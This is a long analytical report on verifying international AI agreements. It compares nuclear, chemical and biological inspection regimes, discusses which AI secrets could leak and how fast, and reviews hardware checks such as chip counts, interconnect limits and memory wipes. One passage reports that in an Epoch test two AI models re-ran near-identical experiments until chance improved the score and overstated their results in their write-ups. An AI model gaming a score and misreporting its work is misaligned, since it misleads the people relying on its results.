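Specialists at Sandia reviewed the 2014 proposal and found practical problems. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the method shows only that objects are alike. If the reference is an empty container, a hundred identical empty containers will pass. Inspectors would therefore need a warhead they trusted as the reference and would have to keep track of it between visits.

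They also found that the method protects the design only if the inspection goes as planned. If a warhead sits slightly out of line with the detectors, the edges of its parts begin to show. If the neutron source fails, the inspectors see only the preloaded pattern, which is the design in reverse. A host might therefore hesitate to use the method even with a genuine warhead.

Later work has made the equipment easier to trust. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a counter that runs no software and has about 500 electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Modern chips contain millions of components too small to inspect this way. The device counts neutrons only at two agreed energies, one that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one that it does not. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly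 enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard errors. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness helps hide the object's exact composition.

The verifier could supply several copies of the device, and the host could take apart all but two to check for sabotage. If the verifier had bugged two of ten copies, there would be a 1 in 45 chance that the host left both intact. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the device on plutonium or on shapes as complex as a warhead's.

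These technical gaps are only part of the explanation, because no treaty has yet required closing them. Past agreements limited missiles and bombers, and Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another. It is therefore unclear whether governments that wanted a deal would trust such a device.

### Centrifuges behind a closed door

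A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and bombs usually about 90. The same machines can produce both, so inspectors have to check that a civilian plant is not making bomb material. But the owners want to protect the design of the centrifuges, because it is commercially valuable and would help another country build a plant in secret.

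Inspectors can do much of this work without seeing a centrifuge, by weighing and sampling the uranium that enters and leaves the plant. Suppose 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium go in, containing 71 kilograms of uranium-235. The plant produces 1,229 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 per cent uranium-235, which contains about 49 kilograms of it, and 8,771 kilograms of waste at 0.25 per cent, which contains about 22. Together these account for the 71 kilograms that went in. If the total were only 66, the inspectors would ask where the other five kilograms had gone.

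But the sums would still balance if an operator fed in extra uranium and removed the product without declaring either. The operator could also rearrange the pipes to make bomb material. To rule this out, inspectors need to see the cascade halls, where the centrifuges stand in long connected rows. Governments and inspectorates argued about this access for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017).

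The project in Walker's title began in November 1980 and brought together six holders of centrifuge technology and two inspectorates, the IAEA and Europe's Euratom. After two and a half years they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access", which *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes. Inspectors could ask to enter the cascade halls a few times a year without warning, and the operator had to admit them within about two hours. They followed an agreed route and looked for changes in the piping, but did not examine the inside of the machines. Two hours gave the operator time to cover sensitive equipment, but not to undo a rearrangement of the plant.

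The arrangement went into use at commercial plants, but it covered only those that a country had declared. The most damaging leak of centrifuge designs had already happened by then.

### What Khan took with him

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. In late 1974, the Dutch part of Urenco asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges. He had unsupervised access to them for 16 days, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He had already written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services, and he returned to Pakistan in 1975.

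Pakistan based its first two types of centrifuge on a Dutch and a German design. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* recounts that Khan's network later passed designs and parts to Iran, which used them to start its own centrifuge programme. Tightening security at the Dutch plant after the theft could not have prevented this. The theft shows why the owners worried about access. But Khan was an employee with a reason to read the documents, and the public record contains no comparable loss through an inspection.

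Stolen designs saved Pakistan and Libya years of research, but they still had to obtain the parts and learn to make them work together. Pakistan started buying components from Urenco's European suppliers in 1975. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges from Khan's network, which at roughly 100 components each meant about a million parts, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. It gave up the project in 2003 without a working plant.

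Some of that practical skill spreads only through people who have it. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped develop a reliable centrifuge in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, American officials persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* in Physics Today.

### Chemical plants and the blinded instrument

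The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons. It also allows international inspectors into ordinary factories, because some chemicals used in products such as inks and pesticides can be turned into nerve agents or mustard gas. A company that makes these chemicals may have secret recipes, unpatented compounds and customers it does not want to name.

The convention deals with this through managed access, which lets a host hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Its rules for challenge inspections, which a member can demand anywhere in another member's territory, let the host put away documents, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it closes off a room completely, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that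 nothing forbidden is happening there.

A full analysis of a chemical sample can identify everything in a company's product. Inspectors use an instrument that separates the sample into its components and breaks each one into fragments, whose pattern helps identify it. In "blinded" mode, the software compares these patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and shows the operator only the matches, so inspectors can check for those chemicals without seeing what else the sample contains.

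This works because governments agreed on the list in advance, but inspectors may miss a weapon that is not on it. Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, were not on the convention's lists until 2020, so a blinded instrument that detected only listed chemicals would have missed them.

Routine inspections of chemical plants have continued for more than 25 years, and by July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. However, international investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013. Challenge inspections were meant for suspicions of undeclared weapons, but no government asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, so the strongest form of managed access remained untested in a real dispute.

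### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. Negotiators began work on one in 1995, and by 2001 their chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under that text, countries would declare certain facilities, such as vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories, and accept occasional visits to them. A country could also request an investigation if it suspected a violation.

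In July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. His government argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous organism with ordinary equipment and clean up before anyone arrives, and many of these organisms have legitimate uses in vaccine research. The United States also argued that visitors could learn about its biodefence and about the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. A company may have spent years developing a strain of microbe or finding the conditions in which it grows best, and someone who obtains a few living cells can grow more.

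Defenders of the protocol replied that it already provided for managed access. During a routine visit, the host would decide what the visitors saw and would not have to give them samples. Several governments, including Britain's, had held practice visits at biological facilities and reported that companies could protect their secrets. American chemical companies were already accepting inspections under the chemical convention. The defenders also said that although no inspection system could guarantee detection, this one would make cheating harder and riskier. Some added that the United States, which was now complaining that the visits were weak, had itself pressed for weaker visits during the negotiations.

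These replies address secrecy better than detection. A host that decides what visitors see can protect a valuable strain, but it can probably hide a forbidden one too. The two American complaints could both be true, although some defenders suggested they were contradictory. In the 1967 rehearsal, inspectors with little access learned secrets and still could not tell real weapons from fakes. Commercial secrecy may not have been the main concern, since inspections might also have exposed secret American biodefence projects. Journalists revealed these projects, including tests of a model of a Soviet germ bomb, in September 2001. The negotiators never adopted the text.

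### Narrow questions with short answers

Under the arrangements that governments put into practice, inspectors could check compliance without understanding the secret. They could check whether the uranium leaving a plant accounted for what went in, or whether a sample contained a listed chemical. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable test, because it allows work with dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes and forbids it for weapons. To judge the purpose, inspectors might have to study a laboratory's whole programme, including the research its owners most want to protect.

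The warhead comparison is meant to answer an equally narrow question, yet no treaty has used it. The verifier must also trust the instrument and the reference it uses. It is much easier to agree on a known quantity of uranium or a published list of chemicals as a reference than on a genuine warhead whose design must stay secret.

Countries that wanted to sell enriched uranium or trade freely in certain chemicals also had a commercial reason to accept inspections, and the inspectors worked for international bodies rather than for a rival. Two governments competing over AI might not have either advantage. They could still limit inspections to narrow questions, such as whether a training run used more than an agreed amount of compute. Judging whether a laboratory's research is dangerous would require inspectors to examine the research itself.

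## What is secret in an AI system, and how easily is it copied?

Many possible rules on AI concern the things developers want to hide, whereas inspectors at an enrichment plant could weigh uranium without looking inside a centrifuge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that, whatever the exact rule, much of the work of checking compliance is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that somebody can test them. It also lists these three as the information that most needs protection from theft.

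The harm from a leak depends a good deal on what leaks. Some of an AI developer's secrets are huge files that would let a rival use a finished model, while others are short ideas that would help the rival build better models of its own.

### What a rival could take

A model's weights are the finished product of training. A rival that copied them could run the model on its own chips within days, free of the developer's usage rules and monitoring, and could train it further for purposes the developer forbids. The rival would save the cost of the original training but would not learn how to train the next model, because it is hard to work out the training steps from the weights. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

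Stolen weights lose much of their commercial value once anyone can download an equally good model for free. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that in early December the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The weights of unreleased models could stay valuable for longer.

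Training code divides one calculation among thousands of chips and keeps it going when some of them fail. Inference code answers many users at once, as cheaply as possible. A rival with both could skip a lot of engineering. If the code had a million lines of 40 characters each, which is an invented but plausible size, it would take up 40 megabytes. Code becomes less useful to a rival as developers change their chips and internal tools, and a Chinese developer using Huawei chips could not run software written for Nvidia chips without adapting it. Showing the code to an inspector is still risky, because it contains the architecture and much of the training recipe in exact form.

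A description of the architecture may take only a few pages and lets a rival build a model with the same structure, though the model is useless until the rival trains it. Developers who release weights for others to run also have to disclose the architecture, so anyone can study the structure of the best downloadable models. Only what closed developers do differently is secret, and it stays secret until someone else publishes something similar.

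The training recipe is probably the most valuable of the short secrets. It covers the mix of training data, the order in which it is used, and how strongly each step adjusts the weights. It also covers reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. A rival that steals weights gets one model, but a better recipe could help it train every later model more efficiently. Much of the recipe could fit in 100 kilobytes, or around 16,000 words. How long the recipe stays valuable depends on how soon others find the same methods.

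The training data are much larger. Developers train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about four bytes each, 30 trillion tokens take up 120 terabytes. Much of this text comes from the public web, so a rival can collect its own. It would gain more from copying the parts the developer bought or made, such as problems written by experts and practice tasks that a computer can mark. These stay useful until models can solve them easily. The rules for filtering and mixing the data are short, and a rival could apply them to its own collection.

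The last kind of secret is what staff know but have not written down. Experienced researchers remember which ideas failed, and can often tell whether a training run is going wrong or whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one. This knowledge isn't stored in a file, and people take it with them when they leave. In 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, interviewed staff at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's faster progress. Verification could expose this knowledge too, since Baker and colleagues include interviews with personnel among their six ways of checking compliance.

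### How long would each take to leak?

Suppose a verifier installs monitoring equipment in a data centre, and the prover fears that it will secretly send data out. The prover can try to isolate the equipment so well that hardly anything escapes. If the limit is 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) per second, the time a leak takes is the size of the secret divided by that rate. For the weights, this is

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10³ bits per second = 8 × 10⁹ seconds

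or about 250 years. The 100-kilobyte recipe is only 800,000 bits, and takes 800 seconds.

| Secret | Assumed size | Time to leak at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Training text (30 trillion tokens) | 120 terabytes | about 30,000 years |
| Weights (one trillion, 8 bits each) | 1 terabyte | about 250 years |
| Code (a million lines) | 40 megabytes | 3.7 days |
| Description of a training recipe | 100 kilobytes | 13 minutes |
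| Description of an architecture | 10 kilobytes | 80 seconds |

These sizes are rough guesses, except for that of the weights, but large errors in them would not matter much. A recipe ten times as long would still leak in a little over two hours. If a thief rounded each weight to 4 bits, losing some quality, the weights would still take about 125 years to leak. The weights also lose nearly all their value if most of the file is missing, whereas one page of a recipe may contain its only valuable idea.

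A tighter limit would not solve the problem. To make the recipe take a year to leak, the prover would have to limit the equipment's output to one bit every 40 seconds. At that speed, a one-page inspection report of 2,000 characters would take a week to send, which would severely hamper the inspection. Limiting what leaves through a cable also has no effect on what an inspector remembers. Restricting outflow therefore protects weights well but algorithmic know-how poorly.

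### Is an idea easy to copy once someone has seen it?

Downloadable models lag the front by only three months, which suggests that secret methods are easily copied. If those methods gave their owners a lasting lead, the lag should be longer. Access to chips does not seem to fully explain the lag either. The model Raschka found closest to the front was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, although Amazon owns far more data centres than Moonshot.

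But the lag does not show how the followers kept up. They may have learned a rival's methods from former employees, found the methods themselves, read about them in published papers, or trained their models on the answers of closed ones. The comparison also leaves out the stronger models that leading developers have not released. The gap varies by skill, and Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The lag is good evidence that a developer's secrets together give it only a short-lived advantage, but weaker evidence that a rival could quickly use any particular secret.

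The history of centrifuges gives a reason for doubt, since Libya obtained designs and many parts and still did not build a working plant. Epoch AI found something similar for AI research in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group tested whether AI models that had never seen the paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) could invent something as good. SDPO is a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

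Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours of computing (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and at similar running times the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how original and successful the results were.

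Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while the test was under way and had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper from their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but abandoned the attempt after several bad experiments. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts scored as well as the original.

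So for AI agents working alone, a full written description was not enough. That supports the view that implementing an idea takes skill the description does not contain. But the test covered only one technique, and a real rival would have experienced engineers working with the models. The test does not show that human researchers would struggle to reproduce SDPO from the paper, or that they would have been slow to think of it.

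The failure to reinvent SDPO, unlike the failure to rebuild it, suggests that a rival has more to gain from seeing someone else's method, because it cannot rely on AI to rediscover it. This may change soon, since Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Published ideas also spread fast. Details of the paper had reached the training data of newer models from two competing developers before Epoch finished writing up its results.

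A rival's compute also limits what it can do with a secret. A recipe for a model that takes 100,000 chips to train is of little immediate use to a developer with 5,000. Some methods help only at large scale, while others look promising in small experiments but stop helping as models grow. A developer with few chips cannot easily find out which methods work at large scale.

However, this makes the secret more valuable to a rival with plenty of chips. Suppose a laboratory tries 50 ideas in small experiments that use 1 unit of compute each, tests the best five at large scale using 20 units each, and finds one that works. The laboratory has used 150 units, but a rival that learns which idea worked can confirm it with 20. Both the United States and China have enough chips to make some use of such a discovery.

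The laboratory's advantage ends when others find the same method for themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that five rival teams each have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding it in any year. The chance that none has found it is then about 33 per cent (0.8⁵) after one year and about 11 per cent after two. Real teams are not independent, because they read the same papers and hire from one another. AI may also help rivals find the method sooner. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff now test many more ideas with AI's help. Before, each idea took a day or two of work, which put them off some experiments.

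An inspector who sees a good idea therefore probably helps the verifier get it sooner than it eventually would have on its own, though how much sooner is uncertain. A few months' head start on one component mattered little between superpowers with thousands of missiles each, but in AI, where the leaders may be only a few months ahead, it could erase most of their lead.

### What Anthropic let outsiders see

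Developers' behaviour suggests they take this risk seriously. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the model's unusually large improvement to human research rather than help from earlier AI models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that improvement, quotes the company's statement that its most direct evidence for this was also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic withheld the details of the advance because they were sensitive, even though publishing them would have made its claim more convincing.

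Later that year, Anthropic gave METR a much closer look. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included measurements from both main stages of training, the compute spent on each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

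METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose these removals and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that these confidential details might help its competitors move faster.

METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

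Much of this material described how the research was going, not how to train a model, but it could still help a competitor. A rival that learns one part of training is improving unusually fast might move its own researchers there. If it learns that the leader has run into a bottleneck, or has found that a feared one does not exist, it can change its plans without running the experiments itself. An inspector might therefore learn something useful without seeing any code.

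Readers could still learn METR's main conclusions. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. An index that combines scores from many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

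METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so an inspector who counted only chips would probably have missed the acceleration.

METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them, and suggested that Congress ask to see the full version.

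The assessment's independence had other limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

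METR's access was useful even where it could publish little of what it saw. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and added that a higher figure was plausible. By METR's calculation, one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned how close the estimate was to 2 without any training method being published.

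A treaty could not easily copy this arrangement. Anthropic had chosen to admit METR, a nonprofit that does not build competing models. A rival government's inspectors could take home what they learned, and that government would have little reason to trust a report that the inspected party had edited. METR was also studying how fast research was moving and why, a broad question to which almost any internal figure might be relevant. Checking whether one training run stayed below a limit would require much less information.

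The redactions are also imperfect evidence of how valuable the secrets are, because a company may withhold data simply because it is embarrassing or ambiguous. Developers do not guard everything equally. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted that laboratories rarely share such data and responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve. A loss curve shows how quickly a developer's models are improving, but not how the developer improved them.

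Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. The evaluators would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor a set of measures, including how Anthropic allocates its compute.

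### Auditors at home, export controls abroad

The American government has also started to encourage outside checks. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments, with Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI.) Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before the standards exist.

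If the companies keep to this, more outsiders will see sensitive material. But a company can require an auditor it hires to sign a secrecy contract, and can sue if the auditor breaks it. It could not do the same with inspectors from a foreign state. Such audits could show that careful outside access is workable, but not that a company could safely give the same access to a rival.

China has proposed controlling exports of some AI know-how. The draft its government published on 16 October 2026 lists 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover running restricted models on computers abroad, but not letting foreigners use them through a website or app. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that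 one purpose was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft's exceptions match the differences between the kinds of secret. A foreign user who sends questions to a model does not receive its weights or its recipe, so the draft does not restrict that access. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, which no government could take back. The controls would apply to what is still secret, which could include some of what a foreign inspector would ask to see. Under an inspection agreement, China might need an exception to its own export rules to show inspectors a listed training method, but probably not to let them count the chips in a building.

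## Which AI limits can be checked through hardware alone?

An inspector can count chips without learning a training recipe, but many possible limits on AI concern more than the number of chips. The table lists eight of them, roughly from least to most revealing. The middle column gives the minimum a verifier would have to learn to be confident that the prover was complying.

| Limit | Least the verifier must learn | Do weights, code or recipe come into it? |
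|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | How many AI chips the country has and where they are | No |
| Shutdown | The same, and that the chips are off | No |
| Inference only | That the chips run finished models and do not change any weights | Not for a rough check; perhaps code, to rule out disguised training |
| Total training compute | How many operations went into each training run | No, if the site is too small to reach the cap; otherwise job records, and perhaps the architecture and amount of data |
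| Share of compute spent on research | What each large job was for | Yes: auditors need code and datasets for at least some jobs |
| Capability thresholds | How each model scores on agreed tests, and that no better model is hidden | The prover must run the weights in the test, but the verifier need not see them |
| Rules on data or methods | Which data and methods the developer used | Yes: these are the recipe |
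| Bans on kinds of research | What the researchers are trying to find out | Yes: code, experiments and plans, including unfinished ideas |

Hardware observations are enough to verify a chip cap or a shutdown, and they can partly verify limits on inference and training compute. For the other limits, they can help show that nobody is using chips in secret, but not that the declared work is allowed.

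### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues, whose study was led from the American research institute RAND, reduce verification to two claims: the prover's declared uses of compute comply with the agreement, and there are no undeclared uses. To check the declared uses, a verifier needs evidence that the prover's models and their outputs were produced as it says and have the properties the agreement requires. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier has to account for the chips' time in known data centres and be satisfied that the prover has no hidden data centre, or scattered collection of chips, large enough for a violation. The framework covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

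A prover that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks. If a verifier would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent (both figures are invented), its chance of catching a determined cheat is 30 per cent. The chance may be lower if the prover combines several small violations, each hard to notice.

Hardware observations help most against undeclared work. But inspectors still have to find out what the chips they counted were used for. Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to knowing its use "a large leap".

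### Why a count does not show use

Somebody standing beside a running server can hear the fans and feel the heat, but learns almost nothing about what it is calculating. Sometimes this does not matter. Imagine a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run. (A US executive order in force until January 2025 required developers to report training runs above that level.) Running at full speed, the whole site performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, so to reach the cap it needs

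10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days. Until then, inspectors can be sure that the site has not broken the cap by itself, whatever it is running. But a site with 100,000 chips could reach the cap in under 12 days, and inspectors would have to find out whether its chips were working on one training run or on many separate jobs.

The prover could declare the compute used in each run, but Baker and colleagues note that this figure depends on the architecture and the training data, so proving it might mean disclosing something about both. Existing rules avoid this problem by trusting developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on such figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

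A political science theory explains why this kind of ambiguity makes arms control harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare 24 weapons technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses look alike, verifiers have to inspect more closely, and if the technology is also widespread, closer inspection is more likely to expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". Arms control failed for almost every technology they place there, including drones, cyber weapons and, from 1970, satellites and other space systems. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

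Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both, so the United States wanted to inspect space facilities as well as missile facilities to verify its proposed freeze. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so American intelligence could easily tell them apart. This change, along with better satellites, helps explain why SALT I did not need inspections.

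Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign that a system was for military use would probably be hidden in its source code, and governments would refuse to show their algorithms for fear of exposing other military systems or commercial products. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what AI they possess, though states would then detect a violation only after it had caused harm.

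The prediction applies best to agreements that would separate military AI from civilian AI. A cap on chips does not require telling the two apart, and a rule that allows inference but forbids training depends instead on the difference between training and inference, which may be easier to observe. The study's data set also leaves out technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors, and AI arguably belongs with those. The evidence from drones and satellites therefore applies to AI only by analogy.

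### Counting and sealing the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start using simple methods immediately. They would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Seals on the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, would show whether anybody had opened one between visits. Ansari argues that verification hardware in general does not have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves traces.

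Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If 2 per cent of the 100,000 chips declared at a site were missing, checking 200 randomly chosen positions would reveal at least one gap about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Inspectors would learn the layout of the building and the type of chip, which a military might want to hide, but nothing about the software.

A verifier might also be able to locate chips by timing their replies to messages from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This could satisfy a government that is willing to reveal roughly where its chips are but not which buildings they are in. The method requires new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one. Each chip would also have to sign its replies with a secret key,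 and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

These checks don't find undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while a country could spread a training run over many ordinary-looking buildings. They warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites, since several sites with around 5,000 chips each might be able to train a large model together.

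### Slowing the links between racks

Training requires much more communication between machines than inference does. In a large training run, many copies of the model work on different data at the same time. After each step, they must exchange gradients, the adjustments each copy has calculated for the weights. For a model with 671 billion weights, at two bytes per adjustment, this comes to 1.34 terabytes sent and the same amount received. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 270 gigabytes a second. In inference, each copy can work alone and exchange little more than text. A rack of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token, needs only 1.4 megabytes a second.

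A limit between these figures should therefore block large training runs while allowing inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), who did this calculation in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, also tested the idea on four chips in two connected machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images sent up to 700 kilobytes a second, more than text or video. A limit of 1 megabyte a second was high enough to generate text, images and video once the model had been loaded, but too low for training to finish in a reasonable time.

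They also tried a published training method that synchronises the machines only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still detected the occasional bursts, which were far larger than anything inference produced.

The test was small, and the monitoring software ran on the prover's own machines, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin say it would be trivial to deceive. A treaty would need separate equipment that the verifier could trust. Better methods of training with little communication might also allow training within the limit. Reinforcement learning, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test, is a more immediate problem because it consists largely of inference, with a small amount of conventional training. Developers now use it for an important stage of training, so an inference-only agreement would have a large gap if the limit failed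 to stop it.

Link limits still appeal to the prover because the verifier sees only how much data passes through a cable, and the prover can encrypt the data. Traffic volume does reveal a little, since the size of the burst when a rack loads a model shows roughly how large the model is. But the verifier cannot use a traffic meter to distinguish even between two similar models, so the meter is of no use for checking capability limits.

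### Wiping the memory

Under a limit of 1 megabyte a second, sending a one-byte adjustment for each of a trillion weights would take about 11.6 days. A patient prover might accept such delays and let each rack train mostly by itself. Regular memory wipes would make that much harder, because they would erase any training progress a rack had made since the last wipe. After each wipe, the prover would reload an approved model and resume inference.

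The verifier has to be sure that the prover erased everything. Amodo Design, the British engineering company that wrote *Memory Wipes*, has been testing a way to prove this without anyone reading the old contents. The verifier sends a short random number, from which the prover's machine calculates enough values to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each answer. A machine that had kept some old data would lack the values that should have replaced it.

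Each value depends on a long chain of earlier ones, so that the machine cannot recalculate a missing value in time to answer a challenge. In Amodo's tests, the main processor could do about 41,000 steps of the calculation in the time allowed, and the company set the minimum needed to recover a value at 65,536 steps. A machine that withheld 1 per cent of its memory from the test would have a 1 per cent chance of failing each challenge, so 500 challenges would catch it more than 99 per cent of the time.

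From these tests, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia GB200 chips, excluding the disks, would take about 43 minutes. Doing this daily would take up about 3 per cent of the prover's computing time. Including the disks would take more than 24 hours, because they write slowly once their fast storage is full. A data centre could perhaps keep its disks outside the sealed racks, but it would have to wipe all the memory inside at the same time, or the prover could move data between parts. Amodo expects that under 1 gigabyte per system would have to be left unwiped to hold the wiping software, about a thousandth of the size of a trillion-weight model. Network switches also have memory, and the company has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

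### What a power sensor can detect

A meter on the building's electricity supply is the simplest sensor, and it may be enough to verify a shutdown. It is too coarse for other limits. Large training runs use a lot of power steadily for weeks, but Ansari points out that climate simulations and other scientific computing can do the same. Software that classifies jobs from power, network and chip data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but in settings where nobody was trying to fool it.

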